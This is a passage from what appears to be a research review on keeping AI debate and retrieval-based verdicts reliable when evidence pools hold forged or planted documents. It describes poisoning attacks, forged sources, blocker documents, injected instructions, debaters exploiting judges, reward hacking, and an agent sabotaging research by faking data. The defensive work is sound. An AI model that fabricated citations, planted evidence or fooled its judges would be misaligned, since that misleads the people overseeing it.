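More searching made the problem worse. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody had asked these models to deceive anyone, so an honest debater who reads a lot may also make many unsupported citations, and a strict rule would penalise those mistakes along with Ben's lies.

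Hirsch and colleagues traced some of these errors to summaries that pass from one AI agent to another. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the agent that summarised all the results of a search made mistakes in 62.0% of sentences. When the researchers gave the report-writing agent original excerpts instead of notes and told it to avoid uncited information, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by about 5 percentage points. Debaters should likewise work from the original documents.

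Automated checks of whether a quotation supports a claim are useful but imperfect. For *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people labelled 70 pairs of medical claims and quotations by whether the quotation supported the claim fully, partly or not at all. One person agreed with an AI judge on 91.4% of the pairs and the other on 88.6%, while the two people agreed with each other on 91.4%. The AI was stricter in all 14 cases where it disagreed with a person. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) found that AI judges and people agreed 80.4% to 95.0% of the time, depending on the AI judge and the person.

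Even 90% accuracy leaves many errors in a long debate. If a checker is right about each citation 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of mislabeling at least one of ten citations. Adding checkers may not solve this. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that when checkers disagree, a majority vote still isn't based on a known correct answer. It recommends measuring the checkers' errors on examples with known answers.

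A support check also passes a good forgery. The rewritten order, for example, fully supports the claim that the council acted because of noise. Tool-MAD could even reward a debater for accurately repeating a planted page. Its judge sees a score for how closely each debater's answers match the retrieved documents, and the judge's instructions describe higher scores as a sign of greater reliability.

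### Challenging where a document came from

To catch a forgery that passes these checks, somebody has to ask where it came from. The organiser could let each debater challenge a source. Whoever cited it would then have to say who published it and when, and produce a copy from somewhere the suspected forger couldn't have changed it. Rahman and colleagues required debaters to attach a web address to each piece of evidence, which at least gives an opponent a place to start checking.

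Debaters should also be able to challenge whether sources are independent. In the earlier example, three independent favourable documents made a claim 93% likely to be true. If Ann shows that two of them copied the third, the judge has only one piece of evidence, and the probability falls to 70%.

Nobody will make a challenge if an outsider has fooled both debaters or if the debaters are colluding. A challenge also can't show that a genuine publisher was wrong.

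A dishonest debater could challenge every true document to waste the judge's time, so the organiser may need to limit the number of challenges. Some honest evidence will also fail a challenge, such as a whistleblower's memo with no second copy. If one company wrote every document on a subject, a strict rule could leave debaters with nothing to cite, and the judge would need the option of answering "not enough reliable evidence".

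These are predictions, because none of the debate experiments above included such a rule. Testing such a rule would require new methods. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, finds that no current benchmark follows the whole chain from a claim to its citation, to the passage cited, and to the reliability of the source.

### Letting the judge look things up

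A judge who can search depends less on the debaters. If Ann and Ben collude to hide the inspection report, the judge might still find it. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) gives a similar role to a separate agent in a system that extracts clauses from contracts. This agent searches the contract independently, while another must defend each extraction with exact quotations. If the system's first reading missed a clause, the system adds it only if both the independent search and the debate support it.

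That works well for a contract that everyone accepts as genuine. But on the open web, the judge's search may return the same planted pages that the debaters read, so the organiser needs to give the judge a source outside the adversary's reach, such as the council's paper archive.

Even when the documents are sound, letting a judge check a few statements against them can make it less accurate. A small experiment posted on an online forum tested this with 106 questions about three invented worlds. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each given a full description of the relevant world, debated each question three times. The judge saw only the debate, but could ask another copy of the model whether the description supported a statement. That copy could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

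The table shows how often the dishonest debater won:

| Judge | No look-ups | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

For the larger judge, one look-up raised wrong verdicts from about 6 to 28 out of 318. The smaller judge's increase could easily be due to chance. The perfect score with 20 look-ups covers only 39 debates, too few to show that the judge did better than without look-ups.

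About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes happened because the model answering its questions rejected something true, or nearly true, that the honest debater had said. In one case, the judge asked whether an organisation had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description included the payment but nothing about a dispute, and the model answered "no" instead of "not addressed". The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. About 80% of its new mistakes happened because it took the confirmation as a reason to believe that debater's whole case.

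Even a fairly accurate checker can mislead a judge when most statements are true. Suppose a judge checks 1,000 statements by honest debaters, of which 950 are true. The checker wrongly rejects 10% of the true statements, or 95, and correctly rejects 90% of the false ones, or 45. So 95 of its 140 rejections, or 68%, are mistakes, and a judge who trusts every rejection will doubt more true statements than false ones.

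The same problem could affect source checks, since automated support checkers also disagree with people about 10% of the time. This is most likely when the judge already does well from the arguments alone, can check only a few citations, and treats each result as decisive. A manipulated pool would make the problem worse, because the errors would all favour one side. Every time the judge looked up Ann's true account of the council's order, the rewritten copy would contradict her.

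Showing the judge the relevant passage instead of just a "yes" or "no" would have exposed the mistake about the penalty. To keep the judge from wasting look-ups on irrelevant facts, the organiser could let the debaters choose what to check, as Bob does in the caffeine protocol when he disputes one of Alice's steps. The forum experiment tested neither change.

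## Filtering and combining suspect documents

Citation rules limit how debaters use documents, but the search may still return false ones. Before anyone argues from the documents, an organiser can have a program remove those that look suspicious, or have a model read each document separately and then combine the answers.

### False sentences in a verifier's training evidence

In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) measured the damage from fluent false evidence aimed at particular claims. They used two collections of fact-checked claims, RAWFC, which has 1,612 training claims with three possible labels, and LIAR-RAW, which has 10,065 with six. For each training claim, the language model Gemma 3 12B wrote five false sentences that pushed towards a wrong label, each from a different angle. For the true claim that Amazon had asked the public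 for donations to pay sick leave to contractors, one false sentence denied that the company had asked, and another said that the support covered only full-time corporate employees.

The false sentences made up 3.1% of the evidence in RAWFC and 7.4% in LIAR-RAW, but they took up to 17.4% and up to 35.2% of the places in the retrieved sets, respectively. The verifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by up to 15.2% on RAWFC and up to 46.9% on LIAR-RAW in relative terms. The larger fall was from 0.280 to 0.148, so the verifier was already weak at choosing among LIAR-RAW's six labels. Each figure comes from a single run.

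Qazi and colleagues falsified only the evidence used to train the verifier, then tested the verifier on clean evidence. The 46.9% therefore measures how badly a verifier performs after learning from bad examples, not how often a properly trained verifier would accept a forged document. During training, many true claims kept the label "true" but came with sentences that denied them. The verifier may have learned to ignore evidence or even to reverse it, which would hurt its performance on genuine documents. The result matters to an organiser who trains a verifier on material from the web. Experiments like GPE, in which the model reads false documents just before it gives a verdict, are a better guide for an organiser who uses an existing model.

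### Filters that look for the odd one out

GLAD, the filter that Qazi and colleagues propose, takes 20 retrieved sentences and drops the ten most suspicious. It combines two signals:

- **Meaning:** GLAD turns each sentence into a list of numbers, as a dense retriever does, and averages its cosine similarity to the other 19. A low average is suspicious. Genuine evidence about a claim tends to cover the same facts, while a false sentence has to resemble the claim but contradict the other evidence.
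- **Wording:** GLAD sorts the sentences into three clusters by the words and word pairs they contain, and treats the largest cluster as genuine. A sentence is more suspicious if its wording is far from that cluster or if its own cluster is small.

GLAD rescales both signals to a range of 0 to 1 and averages them. It caught 70% to 86% of the false sentences, but dropping ten of the 20 sentences at random would already catch about half. The meaning signal alone caught 57% to 78%. The wording signal alone caught only 17% to 27%, so it mostly removed genuine evidence, but adding it to the meaning signal still helped.

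The table shows average F1 scores over five runs. "Recovered" is the share of the lost F1 that GLAD restored.

| Claims and retriever | Clean evidence | False evidence added | With GLAD | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC, Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.570 | 138.8% |
| RAWFC, Qwen | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.563 | 72.0% |
| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.236 | 73.4% |
| LIAR-RAW, Qwen | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.239 | 80.1% |

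The LIAR-RAW results are more reliable than the RAWFC results, because the false evidence lowered the RAWFC score by only about 0.04, which is close to the normal variation between runs. The 138.8% on RAWFC just means that GLAD restored the whole loss. On clean evidence, GLAD changed F1 by at most 0.012, so an organiser could leave it on all the time.

RAGDefender, an older filter introduced in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025), did much worse. Its reported detection rate was 94%, but it caught only 27% to 38% of Qazi and colleagues' false sentences.

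The likely reason is that RAGDefender looks for passages that resemble each other. It estimates how many passages someone has planted, then removes the ones that appear most often among the most similar pairs. This suits attacks on question answering, where every planted passage has to promote the same wrong answer, such as "Mount Fuji" for the world's highest mountain. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, where planted passages outnumbered the others four to one, RAGDefender cut the share of questions on which Gemini gave the planted answer from 89% to 2%. It also worked fairly well when the planted passages varied in wording. But sentences that undermine a claim don't need to share an answer, and Qazi and colleagues' sentences attacked each claim in five ways. The genuine sentences may have resembled each other more, in which case RAGDefender would have removed those instead.

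RAGDefender treats similarity between documents as a sign of forgery, while GLAD treats it as a sign of honesty, and neither assumption is safe in general. GLAD would treat several copies of one false press release as coherent, and would probably discard a lone genuine document among them. Qazi and colleagues didn't test GLAD against an adversary who knew how it worked, and they call such a test the most pressing next step. All the false sentences in their experiments also came from one fairly small model.

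### A vote over ten documents

An organiser can limit how much influence each document has instead of deciding which ones to remove. For example, the model can read each document separately and give an answer each time, so that one false document can change only one answer. If the model reads ten documents together, one of them can affect how it interprets the other nine, especially if it contains instructions to the model.

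Suppose a search about Halvern's bridge returns ten documents, three of them forgeries that blame noise for the ban. Of the seven genuine ones, five blame the cracks and two give no reason. The vote favors cracks 5 to 3. If a fourth forgery replaces one of the five, the vote is tied 4 to 4.

In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into RobustRAG, the first defence of its kind with a mathematical guarantee. In a simple vote, if the leading answer among the genuine documents is ahead of the runner-up by more than k′ votes, adding k′ false documents can't change the result, whatever they contain and wherever they rank.

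With three forgeries, the genuine documents favour cracks by 5 to 0, and 5 is more than 3, so the guarantee holds. With four forgeries, the lead is 4, which isn't more than the number of forgeries, so the guarantee no longer holds. Honest mistakes also reduce the lead. If the two silent documents had wrongly blamed noise, three forgeries would have been enough for a 5–5 tie. In the terms of the earlier proofs, a vote with a wide margin is a robust computation.

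Voting is harder when answers are free text, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" don't match exactly. One version of RobustRAG therefore counts the keywords in the separate answers, discards the rare ones, and has the model answer from the remaining keywords alone. Another version combines the model's predictions for each next word.

The table shows results for the model Mistral 7B with ten passages. "Guaranteed" is the share of questions the model would answer correctly no matter what an adversary put in one of the ten passages, even if the adversary knew everything about the system.

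| Questions | Method | Right without an attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current events, multiple choice | Vote | 81% | 71% |
| Current events, short answer | Keywords | 71% | 38% |
| Common web searches, short answer | Keywords | 61% | 26% |

The guaranteed figures are worst cases. Under two real attacks, the keyword method still got 72% of the short current-events questions right. When five of the ten passages were false, the guaranteed share of correct answers fell to zero.

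An organiser can't use this guarantee to certify an individual verdict. Xiang and colleagues calculated it from passages they assumed to be genuine and questions whose answers they knew. In a live dispute, the organiser might see a vote of 5 to 3 without knowing the correct answer or which votes came from forged passages.

### Keeping the largest group that agrees

Reducing documents to keywords loses a lot of information. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, describe a method that keeps whole documents:

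1. A model answers the question from each document separately, and the system drops any document that doesn't help.
2. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
3. The system keeps the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two groups are the same size, it prefers the one with the higher-ranked documents.
4. The first model reads the remaining documents together and gives the final answer.

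In the Halvern example with three forgeries, the system would keep the five documents that give the cracks as the cause. With four documents on each side, the search ranking would determine which side the system kept, so an adversary who had pushed the forgeries to the top would win.

ReliabilityRAG has two guarantees. Of the k documents, k′ are false and m = k − k′ are genuine.

- **With a perfect contradiction checker:** if fewer than half of the documents are false (k′ < k/2), the system keeps exactly the genuine documents.
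- **With an imperfect checker:** suppose at most a fifth are false (k′ ≤ k/5). The checker wrongly finds a contradiction between two genuine answers with probability at most ε₁, and misses one between a genuine and a false answer with probability at most ε₂. If ε₁ < μ/m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em), where μ is a small constant between 0 and ½ and δ is one between 0 and 1, then for large enough k the probability that any false document survives shrinks exponentially as k grows. The proof also assumes that the checker's errors are independent.

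The condition on ε₁ is demanding. With 20 documents, four of them false, m is 16, so the checker must raise false alarms on fewer than 1 in 32 genuine pairs, or about 3%. With 100 documents, 20 of them false, the limit is below 1 in 160. The checker that Shen and colleagues used was right about 91% of the time on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These scores suggest that the checker may not meet the condition, although they aren't false-alarm rates.

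Shen and colleagues ran simulations that are more useful for small sets of documents. They assumed that the checker raised false alarms on 5% of genuine pairs and missed 20% or 40% of real contradictions. False documents almost never survived filtering unless they made up at least about three of ten documents, or seven of 20.

Both guarantees assume that genuine documents agree with each other, but they often don't. Halvern's 2016 article about noise is genuine, but the system might discard it because it contradicts the council's order. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that when a question has several valid answers, their method favours the one with the highest-ranked support.

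They also tested the system after replacing one of ten documents with instructions to give a wrong answer. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on questions and its score out of 100 for writing biographies.

| Method | Questions: no attack | False document ranked first | Ranked tenth | Biographies: no attack | False document ranked first | Ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents together | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
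| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG gave up almost nothing when there was no attack, and its advantage over RobustRAG was largest on biographies, where keywords lose the most.

The two teams disagree about whether to trust search rankings. Xiang and colleagues ignore them because an adversary can manipulate them. Shen and colleagues argue that search companies have spent more than 20 years defending rankings against manipulation, so getting a false page to the top is hard. Their method for larger sets depends heavily on this, because it samples documents and favours those ranked higher. In their tests with 50 documents, a false document reached the final selection for 0.8% of questions when it was ranked last, 12.3% when it was ranked 25th and 61.4% when it was ranked first. Rankings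 are probably a reasonable defence on well-covered subjects, but a much weaker one in a data void, where the planted page may have no competition for first place.

In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) limit the effect of false documents by comparing small subsets of the retrieved documents. Their system represents each subset as a list of numbers, finds the tightest cluster containing more than half of the subsets, and answers from the subset at its centre. They prove a limit on how far false documents can move that centre, provided that most subsets contain only genuine documents.

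This is stricter than requiring most documents to be genuine. Ten documents make 45 pairs. With two false documents, 28 pairs are entirely genuine, but with three, only 21 are, which is less than half. In a test with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, the system was right 71% of the time and gave the adversary's answer 1% of the time. However, limiting how far the numbers move doesn't limit how wrong the answer can be. Halvern's rewritten order has almost the same numbers as the original but reverses the verdict.

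### One agent for each document

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents MADAM-RAG, a system that combines separate reading with discussion. Each document goes to its own AI agent, which answers the question from that document alone. Another model, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a joint answer with an explanation. The agents read this and can revise their own answers. The discussion ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.

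Wang and colleagues call this a debate, but nobody assigns the agents opposing answers or rewards them for winning, so it lacks the incentives that scalable oversight relies on. The system is also meant to handle questions with more than one right answer. If someone asks when Michael Jordan was born, it should give one year for the basketball player and another for the professor, and reject a false year for either.

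The table compares MADAM-RAG with a single model that reads all the documents together. FaithEval tests how models handle subtle misinformation. RAMDocs, which Wang and colleagues created, also includes ambiguous questions and irrelevant documents. A response counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and no wrong ones.

| Model | FaithEval, together | FaithEval, MADAM-RAG | RAMDocs, together | RAMDocs, MADAM-RAG |
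|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% | 43.1% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5% | 57.7% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% | 38.5% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

On FaithEval, GPT-4o-mini did worse when it read all the documents together than when it read none, which gave a score of 31.0%. Llama gained 15.8 points on the same benchmark, only 5.3 of them from extra rounds of discussion. Most of the gain came from reading the documents separately and combining the answers.

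Wang and colleagues tested the effect of increasing misinformation on 200 questions, each with two right answers supported by one document apiece. They added one, two or three documents promoting a wrong answer. With three, 60% of the retrieved documents were false, and the wrong answer had three times as many documents as either right one. Going from one false document to three cut accuracy by 46% for both the single model and Astute RAG, an earlier method that groups documents by whether they agree. MADAM-RAG's accuracy also fell but remained the highest.

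Assigning an agent to each document protects a true answer that appears in only one document, because that document's agent can keep defending it. But planted documents get agents too, so three copies of one forgery have three agents defending it.

### When genuine sources are scarce or copied

Most of these methods work only if genuine, independent sources outnumber false ones. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that, without such a majority, even a person couldn't find the right answer from the retrieved documents alone. RAGDefender can work without a majority, but only if the forgeries resemble each other enough for it to detect them.

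The genuine documents also have to be useful. Suppose a share u of them gives the right answer and the rest give none. A vote is tied when the contamination ratio of the retrieved set reaches u / (1 + u):

| Genuine documents that give the right answer | Contamination ratio that ties the vote |
|---|---|
| All | 50% |
| Two-thirds | 40% |
| Half | 33% |
| One-fifth | 17% |

In a data void, u can be close to zero, and a single planted page may win.

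Copies break the assumption in a different way, by adding votes without adding evidence. This happens both when newspapers reprint one mistaken news agency report and when an adversary spreads a falsehood across many sites.

Repetition also sways language models when they aren't asked to count. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models on pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, each attributed to a source. The models generally preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Repeating the less credible source's version could reverse that preference. Additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

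The preference for official sources is useful but risky. Every agency and newspaper in the experiment was fictional, so the models trusted them based on their names alone, and an adversary can also choose a respectable name.

### Counting publishers instead of pages

Giving each publisher one vote, however many pages it has, removes the simplest advantage of copying. The result depends on what counts as a publisher. Suppose that, in Halvern, four pages blame the cracks and six blame noise, and that a haulage company owns the three websites that host the six. The other four pages have different owners, but three only repeat the council's order, and the fourth is the engineers' inspection report.

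| What gets one vote | Cracks | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Each page | 4 | 6 |
| Each website | 4 | 3 |
| Each owner | 4 | 1 |
| Each original source | 2 | 1 |

Counting pages gives the wrong verdict, and the other three methods give the right one. Counting websites would fail if the company had registered a few more, and the Pravda network has about 150. Counting owners is safer, but ownership can be hard to trace. Counting original sources is the most accurate measure of independent evidence, though it reduces the honest side's lead from three votes to one. If someone had altered the order before the three reporters read it, all three pages would repeat the forgery, so it is correct to count them as one source.

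RobustRAG could be adapted to give each owner one vote. It can already process passages in small groups and give each group one vote, but it groups passages that are next to each other in the search ranking. An organiser could instead group all passages from the same owner. The guarantee would then depend on how many owners published something false, regardless of how many pages each had.

### Declining to give a verdict

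The organiser knows only the totals, which are 5 to 3 for cracks. If up to three documents could be forgeries, all three might support cracks, and the genuine vote would then be 3 to 2 for noise. A cautious organiser should therefore give a verdict only if the lead is larger than the number of documents that someone could have planted. A vote of 7 to 1 would meet this threshold, but 5 to 3 would not, even though cracks is the right answer. If someone could have altered documents instead of planting them, the lead has to be more than twice the number they could have altered, because each alteration moves a vote from one side to the other.

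The organiser should have a program apply this rule, since many models rarely decline to answer. Schuster and colleagues repeated their test with "can't be answered" as an option, which was the sensible choice when two conflicting facts had no source. Qwen2.5 7B gave that option an average probability of 2.0%, and all three OLMo-2 models gave it 1.0% or less. The highest reported average was 59.4%, for Qwen2.5 32B. These are all older open models, and newer ones may decline more often.

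A system that always declines to answer can't be misled, but it is useless, so Tan and colleagues require a defence to keep accuracy above a chosen level as well as resist attacks. An adversary may also want to prevent a verdict. A company accused of mishandling a safety test, for example, might be satisfied with "not enough reliable evidence". If the genuine vote is 5 to 0 and the organiser allows for three forgeries, planting three makes it 5 to 3 and blocks the verdict. Tan and colleagues mention an earlier attack in which a single "blocker" document made a system refuse to answer a specific question.

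The organiser should therefore decide in advance what happens when there is no verdict, and make sure that neither side benefits. In training, neither debater should then earn a reward. In an important dispute, the case could go to a person who can get documents from outside the pool, such as the engineers' own copy of the Halvern inspection report.

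## Testing a protocol before relying on it

An organiser who has chosen a protocol, written rules for evidence and set up a filter still has to test how often the combination gives wrong verdicts on a manipulated pool, because no published experiment appears to have given two opposed debaters the same falsified set of several documents and left the verdict to a separate judge. Rahman and colleagues let their debaters cite real misinformation but didn't vary how much of it there was, while GPE varied the number of false documents but had no debaters.

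### The nearest published experiment

*When to Trust Context* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) came closest, but it used one passage per question instead of a pool. Its 600 questions covered subjects such as drug doses, geography and Olympic records. Half came with a genuine passage, and half came with a passage that gave a wrong answer. The wrong answer could be subtle (a 2006 census moved to 1966) or absurd (the same census moved to 2106).

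The same model played both debaters and the judge. One debater defended the passage's answer, and the other defended the answer the model had given from memory. The judge read the question, the passage and the debate. The table shows how often the judge was right.

| Model | Passage | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Genuine | 70.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
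| GPT-4o | Falsified | 57.3% | 45.7% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Genuine | 61.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Falsified | 50.3% | 30.0% | 24.7% |

Longer debates made the judge more likely to side with the passage, whether or not it was genuine. Sonnet would have answered 47.7% of the falsified questions correctly from memory alone, about twice its accuracy after five rounds of debate. Small changes did the most harm. After five rounds, Sonnet was right on 2 of the 60 questions with the smallest alterations and 28 of the 60 with the largest.

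Making judges wait for at least one more round, as Michael and colleagues advise, may therefore backfire when the only document is false.

The experiment differs from a debate over a manipulated pool of evidence. The judge read the passage directly, so the debaters weren't its only source. The debater arguing from memory was often wrong too, which left some debates with no correct side. Neither debater could answer a false document with a true one. The models are also old.

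### Protocols, pools and who controls them

A fuller test would give the debaters five documents per claim and vary both the protocol and who controls the documents. Making one, two or three of the documents false would set the contamination ratio of the retrieved set at 20%, 40% or 60%. Another condition would remove a document without adding anything false.

| Who controls the documents | What changes | Protocols | Conditions |
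|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nothing | Direct judging, consultancy, debate | 3 |
| The dishonest debater or consultant | One, two or three false documents, or a removal, and the dishonest side knows about it | Consultancy, debate | 8 |
| An outsider | The same changes, but neither side knows about them | Direct judging, consultancy, debate | 12 |

In direct judging, the judge reads the five documents without help. In the other two protocols, the judge should see whatever it would see in real use. A dishonest consultant always argues for the wrong answer, so the team should compare runs with a dishonest consultant only to runs on sound documents in which the consultant also argued for the wrong answer.

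For the removal condition, the team swaps the decisive document for a genuine one that doesn't bear on the question. In Halvern's case, they might replace the inspection report with a notice about the bridge's opening hours. The judge still gets five documents, all of them true. This condition also helps explain the other results, because replacing a genuine report with a forgery removes a true document and adds a false one. If removal alone lowers accuracy by 8 points and the forgery lowers it by 10, most of the drop comes from the missing report.

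A team needs to check its forgeries before the test starts, because weak ones could make a protocol look more robust than it is. Becker and colleagues had two other models check whether each false passage contradicted the right answer and supported the intended wrong one. Only 27% of the passages for factual questions and 37% of those for moral questions passed. On two of their three question sets, passages that passed lowered a model's accuracy three to seven times as much as those that failed.

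Planting a few false documents that support the right answer is also useful. Liu and colleagues did something similar when they gave their manipulative styles to the correct side in half of the manipulated debates. If these forgeries raise accuracy about as much as forgeries for the wrong answer lower it, the judge is probably just following the documents.

The test should include debaters trained to win, as well as debaters that are only prompted to argue. Carro and colleagues cite work in which debaters trained against a weaker judge learned to exploit that judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains debaters using rewards from an AI judge, and the judge's instructions warn that a debater may cite results that don't exist. A debater that has only been prompted might never try this, so a test without trained debaters could miss it.

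### Claims the judge doesn't already know

A judge who already knows the answer can ignore a forgery, which makes the protocol look more robust than it is. Zhou and colleagues measured each model's prior knowledge by asking it every question 32 times without the passage. They classed a fact as "highly known" if at least 85% of the answers were right and "unknown" if none were. When a model read the falsified passages without any debate, it quickly stopped accepting them on highly known facts as the errors grew. On weakly known or unknown facts, it accepted the passage more than 70% of the time, even when the error was blatant.

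The same check works for choosing test claims, but it needs adjusting when a claim has only two possible answers, because a judge who never picks the right one has a false belief rather than simply being ignorant. The team should keep claims on which the judge's unaided answers split about evenly, or on which human judges give each answer a probability near 50%.

The team should also record the debaters' knowledge separately. Averaging debates in which the honest debater remembers the true answer with debates in which it doesn't would hide the results of the second group, which is the more dangerous case.

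Recent events, unpublished records and invented towns are all suitable material for test questions. RAMDocs, the dataset from Wang and colleagues, has 500 questions with up to two false documents each. Its questions draw on public information, so a team using it would first have to drop any the judge can answer from memory.

### What to measure

Suppose that 100 debates end with 60 right verdicts, 20 wrong ones and 20 in which the judge declines to decide.

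- **Judge accuracy** is the share of all claims with a right verdict, here 60%.
- **The honest side's win rate** is its share of the debates that the judge decided, here 60 of 80, or 75%.
- **Abstention** is the share that the judge declined, here 20%.
- **Confidence when wrong** is the average confidence that the judge stated in the 20 wrong verdicts.
- **Loss** is accuracy with sound documents minus accuracy with manipulated ones, on the same claims. If the judge was right on 80 of these claims with sound documents, the loss is 20 points.

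Reporting only one of the first two figures can mislead readers. Zhou and colleagues also tested their own method, which can abstain, and report 47.46% accuracy for GPT-4o on a group of 60 falsified questions. No whole number out of 60 gives that percentage, but 28 out of 59 does, so they probably left out a question on which the method abstained. The effect here is tiny, but a judge that declined half of its cases could look very accurate if those cases were left out.

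Organisers may want to act only on verdicts that judges are confident in. In Carro and colleagues' debates, which used no documents, keeping only human verdicts with at least 85% confidence raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0% but discarded almost three-quarters of the verdicts. A good forgery could defeat this filter by making judges confident in wrong verdicts.

If the verdicts will serve as rewards in training, the team should also count wrong answers approved and right answers rejected separately. Elasky and colleagues point out that approving a wrong answer teaches a model that bad reasoning is rewarded, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. An outsider who wants to corrupt training would presumably try to get wrong answers approved.

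The protocol that loses the least accuracy when someone manipulates the evidence isn't necessarily the best one. If debate's accuracy falls from 80% to 68% and consultancy's from 70% to 65%, debate loses more but still gives more correct verdicts.

### How many judgements the test needs

Suppose the team wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%. It wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall of that size (the test's power) and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of judgements needed in each condition is

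n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.8, p₂ is 0.7 and p̄ is their average, 0.75. The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% targets. The answer is about 293. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would take about 1,100.

All 23 conditions would need 6,739 judgements. That is manageable with model judges but expensive with people, so a team might use people only for consultancy and debate, testing each with sound documents, with one false document and with a removal. Those six conditions need 1,758 judgements. The team should recruit spare judges, since Liu and colleagues had to exclude 31 of their 400 participants for failing a comprehension check or reading too fast. The full test compares 20 manipulated conditions with sound ones. Even if manipulation had no effect, about one of those comparisons would show a significant difference by chance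 at the 5% level, so the team needs a stricter threshold, which requires more judgements.

The 293 judgements must be independent, so five verdicts on the same claim can't be counted as five judgements, because all five judges may be wrong if the claim is hard or its forgery is good. If each claim gets m verdicts with a correlation of r between them, the team has to multiply 293 by 1 + (m − 1)r.

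| Verdicts per claim | Correlation | Judgements per condition | Different claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 293 | 293 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 645 | 129 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 1,115 | 223 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 1,410 | 282 |

The last two rows are realistic for a model that judges the same case repeatedly. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models on one set of questions. At 0.95, collecting five verdicts per claim nearly quintuples the work and saves only 11 claims. Mixing different models helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

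Reusing claims across conditions makes the test more efficient because each claim serves as its own comparison. Suppose manipulation turns 15% of verdicts from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. About 155 claims, each judged once in both conditions, are enough to detect the 10-point fall in accuracy. A model can judge a claim afresh each time, but a person would remember it, so the team needs different people for each condition.

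### Auditing a model judge

A model judge also makes mistakes unrelated to the documents. When Yang and colleagues compared eight judges, swapping the order of two answers changed 32.0% of the smallest model's verdicts and 14.7% of those from MiniMax-M2.7, one of the better judges. Adding harmless filler to an answer also affected verdicts. The team should run each debate in both orders and add filler to one side's speeches in some of them.

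In Yang and colleagues' own debate experiment, the smallest judge's final verdicts were 31.7 points more accurate than its first-round verdicts when it was paired with a much stronger judge. Some of that improvement may have come from the model learning to format its answers, because the program counted any first-round verdict it couldn't read as "A". The researchers couldn't check this because they hadn't saved the original responses.

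A manipulated pool could cause the opposite error. Conflicting documents may lead a judge to write long, hedged answers that the program can't read, and the fault would then look like a success for the forger. For every run, the team should keep:

- the claim, the pool, the retrieved set and a list of what someone changed
- every response in full, whether the program could read the verdict, and what it did if not
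- the judge's verdict and confidence before the debate and after each round
- the verdict with the sides swapped
- any runs that the team excluded, and why

The early verdicts are especially useful when a panel of judges discusses the case. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that when models debated whether code was correct, one round of discussion removed most of the disagreement that could have exposed errors. Much of the eventual agreement would have formed without discussion, so it is weak evidence that the verdict is reliable. A rule that withholds a verdict when judges disagree should use the votes they cast before the discussion.

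Elasky and colleagues attributed debate's gains to two conditions, a critic who outperforms the judge and a judge who verifies what the critic says. Before the full test, the team can cheaply check whether both conditions still hold with falsified documents. If either fails, the team can fix that before paying for thousands of judgements.

### From test results to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking data. The sketch depends on four claims:

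1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game close to as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small in use, because debate and retraining continue.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

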